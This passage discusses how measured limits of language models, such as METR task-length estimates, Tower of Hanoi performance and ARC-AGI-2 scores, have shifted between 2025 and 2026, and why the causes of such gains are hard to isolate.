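Most of these results describe models from 2025 or earlier, and several apparent limits have since risen considerably. METR, a research organization, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the Apple study, at one hour. By May 2026, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. A model can notice and fix its mistakes in software work, so these estimates do not show that newer models can solve a twelve-disk Tower of Hanoi in one attempt. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a sharp collapse on that puzzle as the number of moves grows.

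ARC-AGI-2 is a more dramatic case. Each of its puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. The earlier score could easily have been mistaken for evidence that such models can't infer unfamiliar rules.

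Unless OpenAI changed the basic design of its network, which outsiders can't check, the architecture did not limit o3's score. But we can't tell from the two scores what did. A program can check a grid as easily as a sum, so developers could have rewarded models on many similar puzzles. They could also have improved pretraining, trained for longer, or let the model reason for longer before answering. To find out which of these changes mattered, researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one of them, and OpenAI has no commercial reason to train such models.
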